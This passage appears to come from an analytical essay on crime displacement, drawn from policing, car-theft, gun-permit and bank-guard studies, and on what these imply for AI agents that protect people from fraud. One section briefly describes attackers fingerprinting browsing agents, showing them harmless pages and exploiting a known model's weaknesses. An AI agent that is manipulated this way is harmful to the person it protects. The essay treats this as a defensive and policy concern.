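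*Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) describes a trial in Medellín, Colombia, in which police increased patrols for six months in 384 hot spots chosen at random from 967. Blattman and colleagues reported small direct effects and no evidence that nearby streets benefited, but the estimates were again too imprecise to rule out displacement.

### Robbery in Montevideo

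Evidence from Uruguay on robbery, a crime committed for money, is more favourable to patrols. Cabrera, Cid and Veneri (2026), in *Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies*, studied a programme that sent extra police to the parts of Montevideo with the most robberies. They divided the city into squares 200 metres wide and used signals from police radios to check where officers went. When a square entered the programme, police presence rose by 48% and robberies fell by 23% over the next four weeks, compared with squares that never took part.

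The researchers followed four rounds of new patrols in 2018 to look for displacement. Robberies fell by 0.102 a week in each newly patrolled square. The drop in neighbouring squares was 0.010, which is indistinguishable from no change. Those squares also got about an hour more police presence a week, which may have offset a little displacement. The study did not measure anything further away.

The result is less reassuring than it first seems because, over the four rounds, the main analysis included 711 neighbouring squares and only 255 patrolled ones. The patrols prevented about 26 robberies a week in the squares they covered. The best estimate is that robberies also fell slightly in the neighbouring squares, but the 95% confidence interval includes a rise of up to 0.02 a week in each, or 14 in total. The data therefore can't rule out that half of the prevented robberies moved next door.

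Police authorities chose the squares in Montevideo, whereas patrols in Bogotá were assigned at random. But the Montevideo programme had a clearer effect on its targets, and displacement is easier to detect when crime has fallen a lot. The two cities differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. Displacement also does not seem to be only a matter of time. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* also cites a multi-year plan in Dallas, where violent crime in the targeted hot spots fell by 11% in the first year with no evidence of displacement.

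### The dispute over the Buenos Aires guards

A dispute over Buenos Aires shows that even a large drop in crime at a guarded place can be hard to interpret. In July 1994 a bomb at a Jewish community centre killed 85 people, and the government put round-the-clock police guards on Jewish and Muslim institutions. Di Tella and Schargrodsky saw this as a natural experiment, because the guards went where terrorists might strike rather than where theft was common. Using data on 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods, 37 of which had guards, they found in 2004 that guards reduced car theft by about 0.08 thefts per block per month, or roughly 75%. They found no effect one or two blocks away and concluded that police deter crime, but only very locally.

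Donohue, Ho and Leahy, in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, noticed that car thefts fell on guarded blocks but rose on the unguarded blocks used for comparison. They give three possible reasons for the rise. Thieves may have moved to the unguarded blocks. Police may have left other blocks to staff the guard posts. In one neighbourhood, more than a third of about 200 officers changed duties. Some of the cars may also have moved, because the government banned parking outside the guarded buildings.

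They then split the unguarded blocks into near ones, up to three blocks from a guarded institution, and far ones. They compared only blocks in the same neighbourhood with identical records of theft before the attack, which left 21 guarded, 218 near and 68 far. Thefts rose by 0.061 a month on each near block relative to far ones, while the change on guarded blocks was indistinguishable from that on far ones. The guards seem to have deterred theft when guarded blocks are compared with near ones, but the comparison with far blocks suggests that they prevented almost none and that thefts rose around them.

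However, thieves driven off the guarded blocks cannot explain the whole rise. It comes to about 13 thefts a month across the near blocks in the matched sample, but all the guarded blocks together had only about four a month before the attack. Even if all of those thefts had moved nearby, most of the rise would need another cause, such as fewer police or more parked cars. Donohue and colleagues use "displacement" loosely, for any increase due to being near a guarded block, and they say the data do not support firm conclusions. Yet Braga and colleagues list the original study among those that found no displacement.

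### Protecting a place and protecting a person

Taken together, the policing studies make it unlikely that all street crime moves elsewhere whenever police protect a place. They don't establish how much of it moves, especially when offenders are after money.

Even that modest conclusion is hard to apply to protective agents. Police on a corner protect everyone who stands there, so a robber has to go somewhere else to avoid them, and the studies largely measure how reluctant he is to do so. A protective agent covers one person, whose neighbours and relatives may have no protection. A fraudster who gives up on that person can dial the next number without travelling, learning a new neighbourhood or entering a rival's territory. The remaining targets may be poorer or more suspicious, but most of the obstacles that keep street crime in place do not apply to him. The finding that street crime seldom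 moves to nearby areas is therefore weak evidence that phone fraud will not move to the next person.

A closer comparison is a scheme that protects some homes and leaves out others on the same streets. A study of one in Liverpool found that burglary fell both in the homes that took part and in nearby homes that did not. This may be because burglars knew about the scheme but couldn't tell which homes were in it.

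## Whether attackers can see who is protected

The car-tracking device Lojack offers a larger test than the Liverpool scheme of what happens when thieves can't tell who is protected. Its sellers in the United States hid it from thieves, while a carmaker in Mexico advertised which models had it.

### How Lojack works

A Lojack unit is a radio transmitter about the size of a pack of cards. The dealer hides it in the car, and it stays silent until the owner reports a theft. The police then activate it remotely and follow its signal, even into a warehouse or a shipping container. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that police recovered 95% of stolen cars with Lojack, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall. The average loss per theft was about $1,000 with Lojack and roughly $4,000 without it.

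Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it has the transmitter, so a thief should be as likely to take it as any similar car, and the owner benefits only after the theft. Gonzalez-Navarro explains in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008) that the company avoids window stickers because a thief who knows about the transmitter can try to defeat it.

### Hidden transmitters in American cities

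Lojack started in Massachusetts in 1986 and served 12 markets by the end of 1994. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, estimated its effect on car theft using data on 57 large cities from 1981 to 1994. According to *Lojack*, a set of teaching slides on the study, the cities that got the device had 1.8 car thefts a year per 100 residents, against an average of 1.2 for all 57, and crime was changing fast everywhere. Ayres and Levitt therefore could not simply compare cities with and without Lojack, so they also collected data on each city's economy, police and age structure.

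"Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution" reports that car theft fell sharply in central cities after Lojack arrived, and by less in the rest of the state. Other crimes hardly changed, and thieves do not seem to have moved to the suburbs or taken up burglary instead. In central cities, every three Lojacks prevented about one car theft a year.

Few of those prevented thefts can have been of cars with Lojack. If a city has 1.8 car thefts a year per 100 residents and one car for every two residents, thieves take 3.6 of every 100 cars a year. Even a device that made a car impossible to steal would prevent only about four thefts per 100 devices, but the estimate is 33.

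In high-crime areas, the benefit of an additional Lojack was as much as 15 times its cost to society. Buyers and their insurers received less than 10% of that benefit, so other people gained at least nine times as much as they did, which makes the displacement ratio −9 or lower in money terms. The buyers' small share also explains why only about 2% of cars in a market had a Lojack five years after it was introduced there.

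Lojack can reduce car theft even when few cars have it, because professional thieves steal many cars. If 3% of cars have Lojack, a thief who takes 100 cars a year has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%, chance of taking at least one that leads the police to him. *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime* (Cook and MacDonald, 2011) attributes much of the effect to arrests of such thieves and of people who run "chop shops", which take stolen cars apart to sell the pieces. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack led police to 53 chop shops. Car theft may therefore have fallen partly because thieves were afraid of stealing a car with Lojack and partly because the most active thieves were in jail. Both effects protect people without Lojack, but only deterrence depends on thieves knowing that it exists.

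### Advertised transmitters in Mexico

In Mexico, Ford had exclusive use of Lojack for several years. It installed the device free in new cars of selected models, but only in four states, which contain the country's two largest metropolitan areas. Its dealers advertised which models were included, so thieves could recognise those models even though they still couldn't find the transmitter.

Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied thefts reported to Mexican insurers between 1999 and 2004. If thieves moved to states without the Lojack tracking device, comparing them with states that had it would overstate how much the device reduced theft, as in the earlier example of people with and without agents.

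He used an interrupted time series instead, which compares each group of cars with its own past. He allowed each state its own trend and tested whether thefts departed from that trend when Lojack arrived. For new cars with Lojack, the estimated coefficient was −0.66. Since e^−0.66 is 0.52, their theft risk fell by 48%. For the same models in states without the system, the coefficient was 0.42, so risk rose by 52%. A simple comparison of the two groups would have shown a 66% fall (0.52/1.52 = 0.34) and missed the increase in states without Lojack.

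The table converts his estimates into thefts a year. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from his standard errors.

| Cars | Thefts a year before Lojack | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lojack models, states with the system | 247 | −119 | −123 to −115 |
| Lojack models, other states | 42 | +22 | +12 to +32 |
| Other models, states with the system | 3,873 | −298 | −761 to +165 |
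| Other models, other states | 824 | +42 | −54 to +138 |

Dividing 22 by 119 gives a displacement ratio of 0.18. Theft risk for the Ford models rose most in the states nearest to those with Lojack, by 156%. Gonzalez-Navarro's explanation is that many thieves steal cars for parts. A chop shop that sells Ford Windstar doors cannot use a Volkswagen, so it gets its Windstars from a neighboring state.

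He found no clear rise in thefts of other models, but the data are too imprecise to rule one out. There were so many of these cars that a small percentage change in thefts would outweigh everything else in the table. In the states with Lojack, thefts of other models could have risen by 165 a year, more than the 119 thefts the device prevented, or fallen by several hundred. The ratio of 0.18 therefore covers only one kind of displacement.

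An interrupted time series cannot separate the programme's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. This is less worrying here because theft risk for the Ford models had been flat before the programme, Lojack did not change how many of them were insured, and Ford wanted to sell more cars, not to fight a local crime wave. When Gonzalez-Navarro used only the most distant states as a comparison group, the rise in nearby states stayed the same and the fall for protected cars was slightly smaller. However, only four states had the system, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the narrow ranges in the first two rows suggest. His estimates also changed a good deal between versions. The 2008 draft reported that most of the prevented thefts had moved to neighbouring states.

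The Mexican programme also included some hidden protection, because thieves could not tell which owners had kept the tracking service after the first year. Keeping it cost about $100 a year, and only 60% of owners did. Theft risk was 51% lower in a car's first year and 44% lower in its second, so owners who let the service lapse seem to have kept much of its protection. Thieves may have been unsure which cars still had the service, or may not have known that owners could cancel it.

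### What else differed between the two countries

Two studies of two countries cannot prove that hiding the same device turned a harm to other people into a benefit, although Gonzalez-Navarro draws roughly that conclusion and theory predicts it. The two cases also differed in other ways. More than half of vehicle thefts in Mexico happened at gunpoint. American dealers sold Lojack to anyone who wanted it, so it was spread thinly across all kinds of cars, while in Mexico Ford put it in every new car of a few models. The researchers also used different methods, and nobody assigned the device at random in either country.

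Another problem is that the Mexican thefts moved to states where Lojack had no tracking equipment. Thieves had no reason to fear the device there, whether or not they could recognise the cars that carried it. American thieves could have made the same move by driving to a city without Lojack. Visibility is tested most directly where thieves could choose between a Ford with the device and another car without it, but the results there are too imprecise to show whether thefts shifted to the other cars. They do show that thefts fell far more for the models known to carry Lojack than for other cars, where the estimated fall was only 8%. In the United States, where thieves could not tell which cars had the device, most of the benefit went to people without it.

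Evidence from another American measure makes the contrast between countries less important. A 1984 federal law led manufacturers to stamp identification numbers on the main parts of frequently stolen models. Cook and MacDonald report a government analysis which found that theft then shifted from new cars with marked parts to older cars without them, by as much as 20% when the marked cars were new and by less as they aged. Thieves can tell a new car from an old one, so protection they could recognise seems to have moved theft in the United States too.

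### A published list of gun owners

In Memphis, Tennessee, burglars became able to learn more about who was protected, while protection itself stayed much the same. In December 2008 a local newspaper, the *Commercial Appeal*, published a searchable online list of people with permits to carry a handgun. It gave their names and zip codes but not street addresses. Hardly anyone looked at it until the following February, when readers checked whether the suspect in a shopping centre shooting had a permit. The list had almost 590,000 page views that month.

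The National Rifle Association, a gun lobby, said the newspaper had shown burglars where to find guns. It also argued that everyone is safer when criminals can't tell who is armed. The newspaper replied that burglars would avoid homes where they knew the owner might have a gun.

*Guns, Privacy, and Crime* (Acquisti and Tucker, 2022) compared burglaries in 54 zip codes in the 15 weeks before and after the publicity, dividing the zip codes into thirds by number of permits. Compared with the middle third, zip codes with the most permits had about 1.9 fewer burglaries a week each, a drop of roughly 20%, while those with the fewest had about 1.4 more. Burglars apparently used the list to choose neighbourhoods, as the newspaper had predicted, and people in areas with few guns had more burglaries as a result.

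Several checks support this reading. Acquisti and Tucker found no significant change in assaults or shootings, crimes that people seldom use a database to plan. Permits too recent to appear on the list had no significant effect. There was no similar pattern in burglaries in Jackson or St Louis, although the researchers had to predict how many permits each zip code in those cities had. Gun thefts did not rise in the areas with the most permits.

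The two figures cannot give a displacement ratio because both are relative to the middle third. Suppose publication had added half a burglary a week to each middle zip code. The change would then be −1.4 in a top zip code, +0.5 in a middle one and +1.9 in a bottom one, a net increase of one burglary a week across the three. If publication had instead removed half a burglary a week from each middle zip code, the changes would be −2.4, −0.5 and +0.9, a net decrease of two. The study shows that burglary was redistributed between neighbourhoods, but not whether the list raised or lowered the total in Memphis.

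*Does the disclosure of gun ownership affect crime?* (Tannenbaum, 2020) studied two New York counties where the names and full addresses of all handgun permit holders suddenly became public. It found little evidence that this deterred crime against permit holders or their peers. A burglar can learn much more from addresses than from zip codes, so the New York result is a reason to doubt that the Memphis pattern is general. Memphis may have been unusual because permits were so common (roughly one for every three homes) and the list received so much publicity.

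### How an attacker could recognise an agent

No study has measured whether fraudsters pass over people with AI agents. Researchers have begun to measure whether anyone can recognise an agent, and the answer depends on where the agent operates.

A caller can recognise a call-screening assistant from its greeting within a few seconds. An agent that only listens is easier to hide. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) describes a detector that, like Google's Scam Detection, warns the user during the call. If only the user notices the alert, the caller learns nothing until the user hangs up, and by then the caller has already put effort into the call. Google's version loses this advantage because the caller can hear it beep.

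In written conversations, the main clue that an AI is replying is its style, and fraudsters may have little time to look for it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes compounds where coerced workers each manage dozens of romance scam conversations at once. Some anti-fraud systems depend on scammers failing to notice an AI. The British phone company O2 built Daisy, an AI that poses as a grandmother to keep scammers talking. According to *Beyond the Prank* (2026), a study of people who waste scammers' time as a hobby, Daisy's designers used recordings of real scam calls to make its replies sound like a victim's. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a system in which ChatGPT drafts replies to real email scammers and approved drafts are sent. These decoys have no principal to protect, but a protective agent could go unnoticed in the same way.

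Websites have much more information. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site and had seven AI browsing agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, book flights, shop and post in a forum. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and 56 students did the same tasks. The agents often used ordinary browsers, so technical details of the browser helped only a little in identifying them, and their behaviour helped more. Some pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A program trained on such habits recognised all seven agents, while a commercial detector from Cloudflare, a web security company, detected only one.

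These results probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice. The researchers trained and tested it on the same agents, tasks and website, and agents may start to move the mouse more like people do. But the method needs only a script on a web page, and the researchers have made theirs public. The operator of a fake shop could install one as easily as an honest retailer could. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) adds another source of clues, the timing and technical format of an agent's network traffic.

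An attacker who recognises an agent could show it a harmless page and save the scam for human visitors, which would shift harm onto people without agents. He could also attack the agent. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which tries to identify the AI model behind an agent from its actions, cites earlier work showing that an attacker who knows the model can exploit its particular weaknesses. In that case, recognising the agent would help the attacker harm the person it protects, and people without agents might be left alone.

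### Why hiding an agent may not be enough

Lojack suggests that hidden protection can help everyone even when few people have it, but most protective agents don't expose attackers to the severe penalty that made this possible. A thief who steals one car with Lojack may go to prison, while a fraudster who calls one person with a hidden agent loses a few minutes. If 3% of the people he calls have an agent, he will almost certainly reach one within 100 calls, but on average only three of those calls are affected. He has no reason to stop unless he was already barely breaking even.

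A hidden agent would work more like Lojack if encountering it made the fraudster lose something he couldn't easily replace. Scammers sometimes tell decoys which bank account to send money to, and researchers use how often this happens to judge how well a decoy works. If the agent passed on the account details and the bank froze the account, a single call with the agent could keep the scammer from collecting the money from several successful calls. As with Lojack, this would require an institution to act on the information.

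Commercial incentives also differ. Lojack's seller had a reason to hide the device because owners wanted their stolen cars back. People who buy call screening want fraudsters to go away, so the supplier has a reason to make the protection obvious.

### Secrecy and disclosure

The law may prevent suppliers from hiding an agent. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Act exempts systems authorised by law to detect or prevent crime, but a consumer app does not qualify merely because it screens for fraud.

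Websites have their own reasons to want agents to identify themselves, such as controlling access or charging for automated visits. Some detection companies support Web Bot Auth, which lets agents prove what they are by signing their requests cryptographically. Wang and colleagues point out that such schemes are voluntary and that many agents do not identify themselves. Because a malicious operator can choose not to sign, the signature would identify mainly the honest agents, and a fake shop could read it as easily as a real one.

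Disclosure rules make it easier for fraudsters to avoid protected people. Even a rule that an agent must answer truthfully when asked whether it is an AI would let a fraudster identify protected people with one question. But secrecy would cause problems for honest callers. A clinic calling with test results needs to know whether it has reached the patient or her software, which it cannot tell if the agent pretends to be her.

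The conflict is much weaker for agents that only advise. A detector that listens and warns its principal does not speak to the caller, so it has no AI conversation to disclose, though a caller may still object to software analysing what he says. When an agent does speak, its greeting usually reveals both that an AI has answered and that the person behind it is well protected. It may help to separate these two facts. If phones used the same greeting for simple message-taking as for advanced fraud screening, callers would know they were talking to a machine but not how good it was at catching fraudsters. Fraudsters could still avoid everyone with an assistant, as Mexican thieves could avoid certain Fords, so a shared greeting would help only people with basic assistants. People whose phones have no assistant would remain easy to pick out.

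## How the effect changes as more people are protected

How much it harms unprotected people to be easy to identify depends partly on how many of them there are. When coverage (the share of possible targets with protection) is low, an attacker who avoids protected people has many others to choose from. As coverage rises he has fewer, and he may either concentrate on them or decide that they are no longer worth looking for. Nobody has measured which happens with AI agents, but researchers have studied bank guards, steering locks and engine immobilisers at coverage from under a tenth to nearly complete.

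### Guards at Italian banks

*The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2019) uses a yearly census of all registered Italian bank branches from 2000 to 2009, which records each branch's location, robberies and security measures. The average branch faced a 7% chance of an attempted robbery each year, and about 8% of branches had a guard. The guards stood outside in uniform, so robbers could see which branches were guarded. Robbers who could not rob one bank also seem to have looked for another. In Milan, people who had robbed a bank chose a bank for their next commercial robbery 90% of the time, although banks made up only a tenth of the businesses robbed.

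Banks hire guards where robbery is likely, so a simple comparison of branches makes guards look almost useless. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni therefore compared branches within the same square on a map. As they shrank the squares to 25 kilometres across, the estimated effect of a guard grew from almost nothing to about four percentage points. The estimate stayed close to that in squares as small as 500 metres. This suggests they had removed most of the bias, though nobody assigned the guards at random.

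They conclude that a guard cuts a branch's risk by 35–40% and that about half of the risk removed moves to nearby unguarded banks. In their preferred estimate, a guard lowers his own branch's risk by 3.4 percentage points, and an unguarded branch's risk rises by 1.9 points if all the other branches in its 500-metre square have guards. The first guard hired in a square therefore has a displacement ratio of 1.9/3.4, or 0.56. They found no significant displacement to guarded banks, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out. They also found no significant displacement in squares two kilometres across or larger, perhaps because distant branches are poor substitutes.

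The benefit of hiring a guard can depend on whether the neighbouring bank branch already has one. Suppose two neighbouring branches each have a 9% risk of robbery a year, so that 100 such pairs have 18 robberies. If one branch in each pair hires a guard, its risk falls to 5.6% and its neighbour's rises to 10.9%, for a total of 16.5 robberies. If the neighbours then hire guards too, and robberies do not move to guarded banks, every branch has a risk of 5.6% and the total falls to 11.2. Across the 100 pairs, the first guards prevent 1.5 robberies a year and the second guards prevent another 5.3.

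### Why banks can settle at few guards or many

The second bank to hire a guard also gains more from him than the first did. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni define the guard premium as the fall in a bank's risk of robbery when it hires a guard. A bank hires when this premium exceeds the cost of a guard divided by the loss from a robbery. The premium rises as more neighbouring banks hire guards, because each guard pushes robbers towards unguarded banks.

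Suppose a robbery costs either bank in the example €1 million and a guard costs €40,000 a year. If neither bank has a guard, hiring one saves €34,000 (3.4% of €1 million), so neither bank does. If the other bank already has a guard, hiring one saves €53,000 (5.3%), so the bank hires one. The banks can therefore settle at no guards or at two, and in either case neither would gain by changing its decision alone. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni calculate from their estimates that both outcomes are possible when a robbery costs between €662,000 and €1.37 million.

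Whether two guards are better than none depends on which losses are counted. Counting only guards' pay and the banks' own losses from robbery, the two banks together expect to lose €180,000 a year with no guards and €192,000 with two, so they would be better off without any. If each robbery also does €500,000 of harm to staff and customers, which the banks ignore, the total is €270,000 with no guards and €248,000 with two. A single guard is the worst arrangement in both cases, because he costs €40,000 and more than half of the robberies he prevents at one bank happen at the other instead.

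### Requirements, bans and taxes

Economists often recommend a tax on behaviour that harms others, as Shavell did for visible precautions. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni prefer to require guards or ban them, because a tax may leave both outcomes possible. In the example, a tax of €5,000 per guard raises the cost to €45,000. The first guard is still not worth hiring and the second still is, so the tax only changes how much guarded banks pay. To make two guarded banks give up their guards, the tax would have to exceed €13,000, and it would then work like a ban. A subsidy of more than €6,000 would get the first bank to hire a guard and the second to follow. A government could therefore use a tax or subsidy to change what the banks do, but it would need to know these thresholds, whereas to choose between a requirement and a ban it needs to know only which outcome is better.

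Maheshri and Mastrobuoni suggest restricting bank guards in sparsely populated areas, where guards prevent few robberies and a large share of those move to unguarded branches nearby. They suggest that large cities consider encouraging or requiring guards. In their simulation of a ban on guards, most areas 25 kilometres across have no more than five extra robberies, while Rome, Naples, Milan and Palermo each have more than 50. When every bank must hire a guard, simulated robberies fall by more than 75% in almost all of Italy. That figure is probably too high, because the simulation subtracts about four percentage points from the risk of every unguarded branch, and the average risk is only 4% to begin with in the half of provinces with the fewest robberies.

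Guards may also cost more than they are worth. In the simulations, an additional guard reduces the cash stolen by about €1,000 a year at first, and by less as banks hire more guards. The case for requiring guards at €40,000 each therefore depends on harms that Maheshri and Mastrobuoni could not measure, such as fear among staff and customers. Requiring cheaper protection is much easier to justify, and governments have tried it with cars.

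### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

*Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) describes how West Germany and Britain introduced steering locks. West Germany required anti-theft devices on new cars and motorcycles from July 1961 and on those already on the road by the end of June 1962, and manufacturers chose steering locks. British manufacturers agreed to fit the locks only to new cars, starting with new models in 1970 and extending to all new cars in 1971.

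German vehicle thefts were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960. (British researchers put the fall in car theft at 63%, but only the earlier figure included motorcycles.) By 1970 the number of thefts had returned to its 1960 level, but there were many more vehicles, so the risk to each one was lower.

Car thefts in Britain were 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969. Steering locks protected the cars that had them, as new cars fell from 20.9% of thefts in one sample to 5.1%. But the risk for older cars nearly doubled. Only 37% of cars in London had steering locks by 1973, so thieves could still easily find cars without them. Some of the increase in thefts would probably have happened anyway, because car theft was already rising. The theft rate levelled off only around 1980, when researchers expected 81% of London's cars to have locks.

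The countries differed in their locks as well as their coverage. West Germany had a central testing facility for locks, while London police reported that they could overcome many of the British ones. The German rule still exempted slow mopeds, and thieves could wheel a locked motorcycle away by lifting its front wheel. By 1980 mopeds and motorcycles made up 70% of German vehicle thefts. Some thieves may have switched to them from cars, but many of the thefts may have happened simply because these vehicles were easy to take.

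### The European immobiliser rule

An electronic immobiliser keeps a car's engine from starting without the right key, which stops thieves from hot-wiring the car. The European Union required one in all new cars from October 1998. *The engine immobiliser* (2016), a study of the rule, estimated that the device reduced car theft by 40%, after accounting for thefts that shifted to cars without one. Preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at €50 each, or €1,700. One vehicle theft costs society about €6,600, according to a British estimate.

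In *The Engine Immobilizer*, an earlier version of the study, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) explain how they separated the two effects. They followed thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Immobilisers became standard in different models in different years, which let them distinguish the device's effect from the effects of a car's age and of general changes in crime. Thieves could not see an immobiliser from outside, but a Dutch number plate shows roughly how old a car is, and everyone knew that the Peugeot 205 was older than the 206.

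In that version, the risk of theft fell by 37% for cars with the device and rose by 30% for cars without it, both compared with the time before protected cars came on the market. (These figures convert the coefficients −0.46 and 0.26 in the same way as those for Mexican cars. Van Ours and Vollaard read them directly as 46% and 26%.)

On these estimates, total theft depends heavily on coverage. If all cars start with the same risk and half have immobilisers, theft falls by only 3.5%, to 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 1.30 = 0.965 of its former level. At 90% coverage the fall is 30%, and at full coverage 37%. This calculation is rough, because it assumes that the risk for unprotected cars stays 30% higher at every level of coverage, and the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from almost nothing to 67%. But it shows how a device can work well on every car that has it and still barely reduce theft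 across a country until most cars have it.

The immobiliser also worked about twice as well on the cheapest types of car as on the others. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that joyriders, who tend to take cheap cars, were easier to deter than professional thieves. They justify making immobilisers mandatory mainly by people's tendency to neglect rare risks, but add that a requirement probably removes easy targets sooner than voluntary use would.

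The Netherlands also required burglary-resistant windows and doors in new homes. According to Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, Vollaard and van Ours's study of this rule found no evidence that burglars turned to older homes instead, although they might have gone farther away. New homes tend to stand together, whereas old and new cars often park on the same street, so a burglar who failed at a new home may have found no older one next door. Some burglaries may also have moved undetected. Homes last much longer than cars, so for many years a rule for new homes covers only a small share of homes, and any displaced burglaries are spread thinly across the rest.

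### Whether theft falls only after most cars have protection

Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) compared seven countries in *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a report for Britain's Home Office. They estimated when half of each country's vehicles first had immobilisers, and examined recorded thefts in the five years before and after.

| Country | Half of vehicles have immobilisers (estimate) | Vehicle theft, five years before | Vehicle theft, five years after | Burglary, five years after |
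|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2000 | −33% | −41% | −29% |
| Scotland | 2000 | −31% | −35% | −33% |
| Netherlands | 2000 | −5% | −44% | +5% |
| Sweden | 2000 | +9% | −39% | −16% |
| Australia | 2000 | +9% | −46% | −40% |
| United States | 2006 | −2% | −34% | −4% |
| Canada | 2006 | −6% | −46% | −24% |

Morgan and colleagues conclude that immobilisers had their main effect once about half of vehicles had them. Data from five of the seven countries fit a sudden change at that point. The other two, Scotland and the combined England and Wales, do not fit, because thefts there had already fallen by about a third and then fell only slightly faster. Burglary is a useful check, since immobilisers don't protect houses. In Australia burglary fell almost as much as vehicle theft, so something else was probably reducing both, possibly a drop in heroin use. The Netherlands and the United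 States provide the best evidence for an effect of immobilisers, because burglary there hardly changed.

The American date is doubtful, however. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that only about a third of cars in the United States had immobilisers by 2010. If they are right, American thefts fell sharply well before coverage reached half. The evidence is stronger for a delayed effect in several countries than for any particular threshold.

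Western Australia tried to get immobilisers into cars faster by including old ones. It began subsidising immobilisers for old cars in 1997, but few owners took up the offer. From 1999 it required them in new cars and in almost any used car that changed hands. By 2008 thieves in the state were taking cars under five years old more than any other age group, while in Australia as a whole they still preferred cars aged 15 to 19. Vehicle theft in the state had fallen 64% from its peak by 2009, and the country as a whole didn't see a similar fall until 2013. But thefts in Western Australia may have started falling before the scheme, so the scheme may not explain the whole decline.

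In *The great American car crime decline*, Farrell (2025) disputes the idea that immobilisers did little before they were common. General Motors began installing them in 1986, starting with the models that thieves took most. In 1985, the company made eight of the ten American models with the highest theft rates, and its cars made up 54% of new-vehicle thefts. In the models that received immobilisers, yearly thefts per 1,000 new cars fell from an average of 9.5 in 1983–1988 to 2.1 in 1992–1995. The rate in comparable models without them stayed close to 4.4.

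Those comparable models show no sign of displacement, but thieves may have turned to other cars. As General Motors and Ford protected their most stolen cars, theft rates rose for Chryslers and Hondas, a rise that Farrell attributes partly to displacement.

Farrell credits immobilisers with the whole 80% fall in American vehicle theft between 1990 and 2020. The comparison of car models is strong evidence that immobilisers protected the cars that had them, but much weaker evidence that they caused a national decline over 30 years, during which other crimes also fell. The comparison also shows that the share of all cars with protection can be a misleading measure of coverage. If a tenth of cars suffer half of the thefts, protecting that tenth covers half of the problem. The same would be true of AI agents if the people defrauded most often got them first.

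### The last unprotected cars

The United States never required immobilisers, and Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars there without them after the device had become standard in the industry. Thefts of these cars rose from 2021 and spread from state to state, according to HLDI, an insurers' research body. Dealership Guy (2025), a trade newsletter, cites a National Insurance Crime Bureau figure showing that these thefts were 95% higher in the summer of 2022 than in 2021.

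These thefts were not necessarily displaced from better-protected cars. The Georgia Attorney General (2025) describes an epidemic of theft and joyriding, and many of the joyriders may never have tried to steal anything else, in which case the unprotected cars attracted new crime. Either way, owners of the unprotected cars gained no lasting safety from most other cars being hard to steal.

In February 2023 the companies introduced a free software update that stops many of these cars from starting without the key. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that about 30% of eligible cars had it by the end of 2023. Owners with the update made 53% fewer theft claims than owners without it, and 64% fewer claims for theft of the whole car. HLDI (2025), using data up to 2025, found 46% fewer theft claims among owners with the update.

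If thieves moved on to cars without the update, these differences overstate its benefit. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* reports that theft claims for all the cars together were 11.5 per 1,000 insured vehicle years in the first half of 2023 and 11.7 in the second half. Displacement could explain why the overall rate did not fall, but so could a rise in thefts that the update only slowed. Too few cars had the update in 2023 to tell.

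Vandalism claims rose from 6.8 to 9 over the same period, and were more common for cars with the update than for those without. Thieves presumably broke in before discovering that the car would not start. Updated cars carry a window sticker to prevent such break-ins, but it may do so by sending thieves to cars without a sticker.

Some owners could not get the update because it needs a factory alarm, which some cheaper versions of the cars lack, as Automotive Dive explains. It also failed for some who did get it. Fortune (2025) reports on a man whose car was stolen nine times, seven of them after the update. In December 2025 Hyundai and Kia settled with 36 state attorneys general and agreed to put immobilisers in all future cars sold in the United States. They will also fit a metal sleeve to protect the ignition of existing cars, including those that already have the update. The Minnesota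 Attorney General (2025) says this could cost the companies more than $500 million.

### What this suggests for agents at 10%, 50% and 95% coverage

What follows about AI agents is inference. The example is again 1,000 people who each face a 10% risk of fraud a year, which an agent cuts to 2.5%. The table shows two possibilities for visible agents. In one, half of the prevented frauds always move to people without agents. In the other, displacement falls with rising coverage, as it would for Italian bank guards. The guard estimates imply a displacement ratio of about 0.56 × (1 − c), where c is coverage, assuming that an unguarded bank's risk rises in proportion to the share of its neighbours with guards.

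| Coverage | Risk of the unprotected if half always moves | Total frauds | Risk of the unprotected if agents work like guards | Total frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 96 | 10.4% | 96 |
| 50% | 13.8% | 81 | 12.1% | 73 |
| 95% | 81% | 64 | 14.0% | 31 |

When 10% of people have agents, the risk to everyone else hardly changes, because the displaced frauds are spread over the 900 people without agents. An evaluator would struggle to detect these frauds, so early evidence that agents do no harm to others would reveal little about what happens as coverage grows.

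At 50% coverage, the two columns still differ only modestly, but many people bear the extra risk. If agents work like guards, displaced frauds peak here, at about 10 a year. The experience with cars suggests the number could be higher. Older British cars became much more likely to be stolen when well under half of cars had steering locks, and the Dutch estimates imply that half coverage might barely reduce the total.

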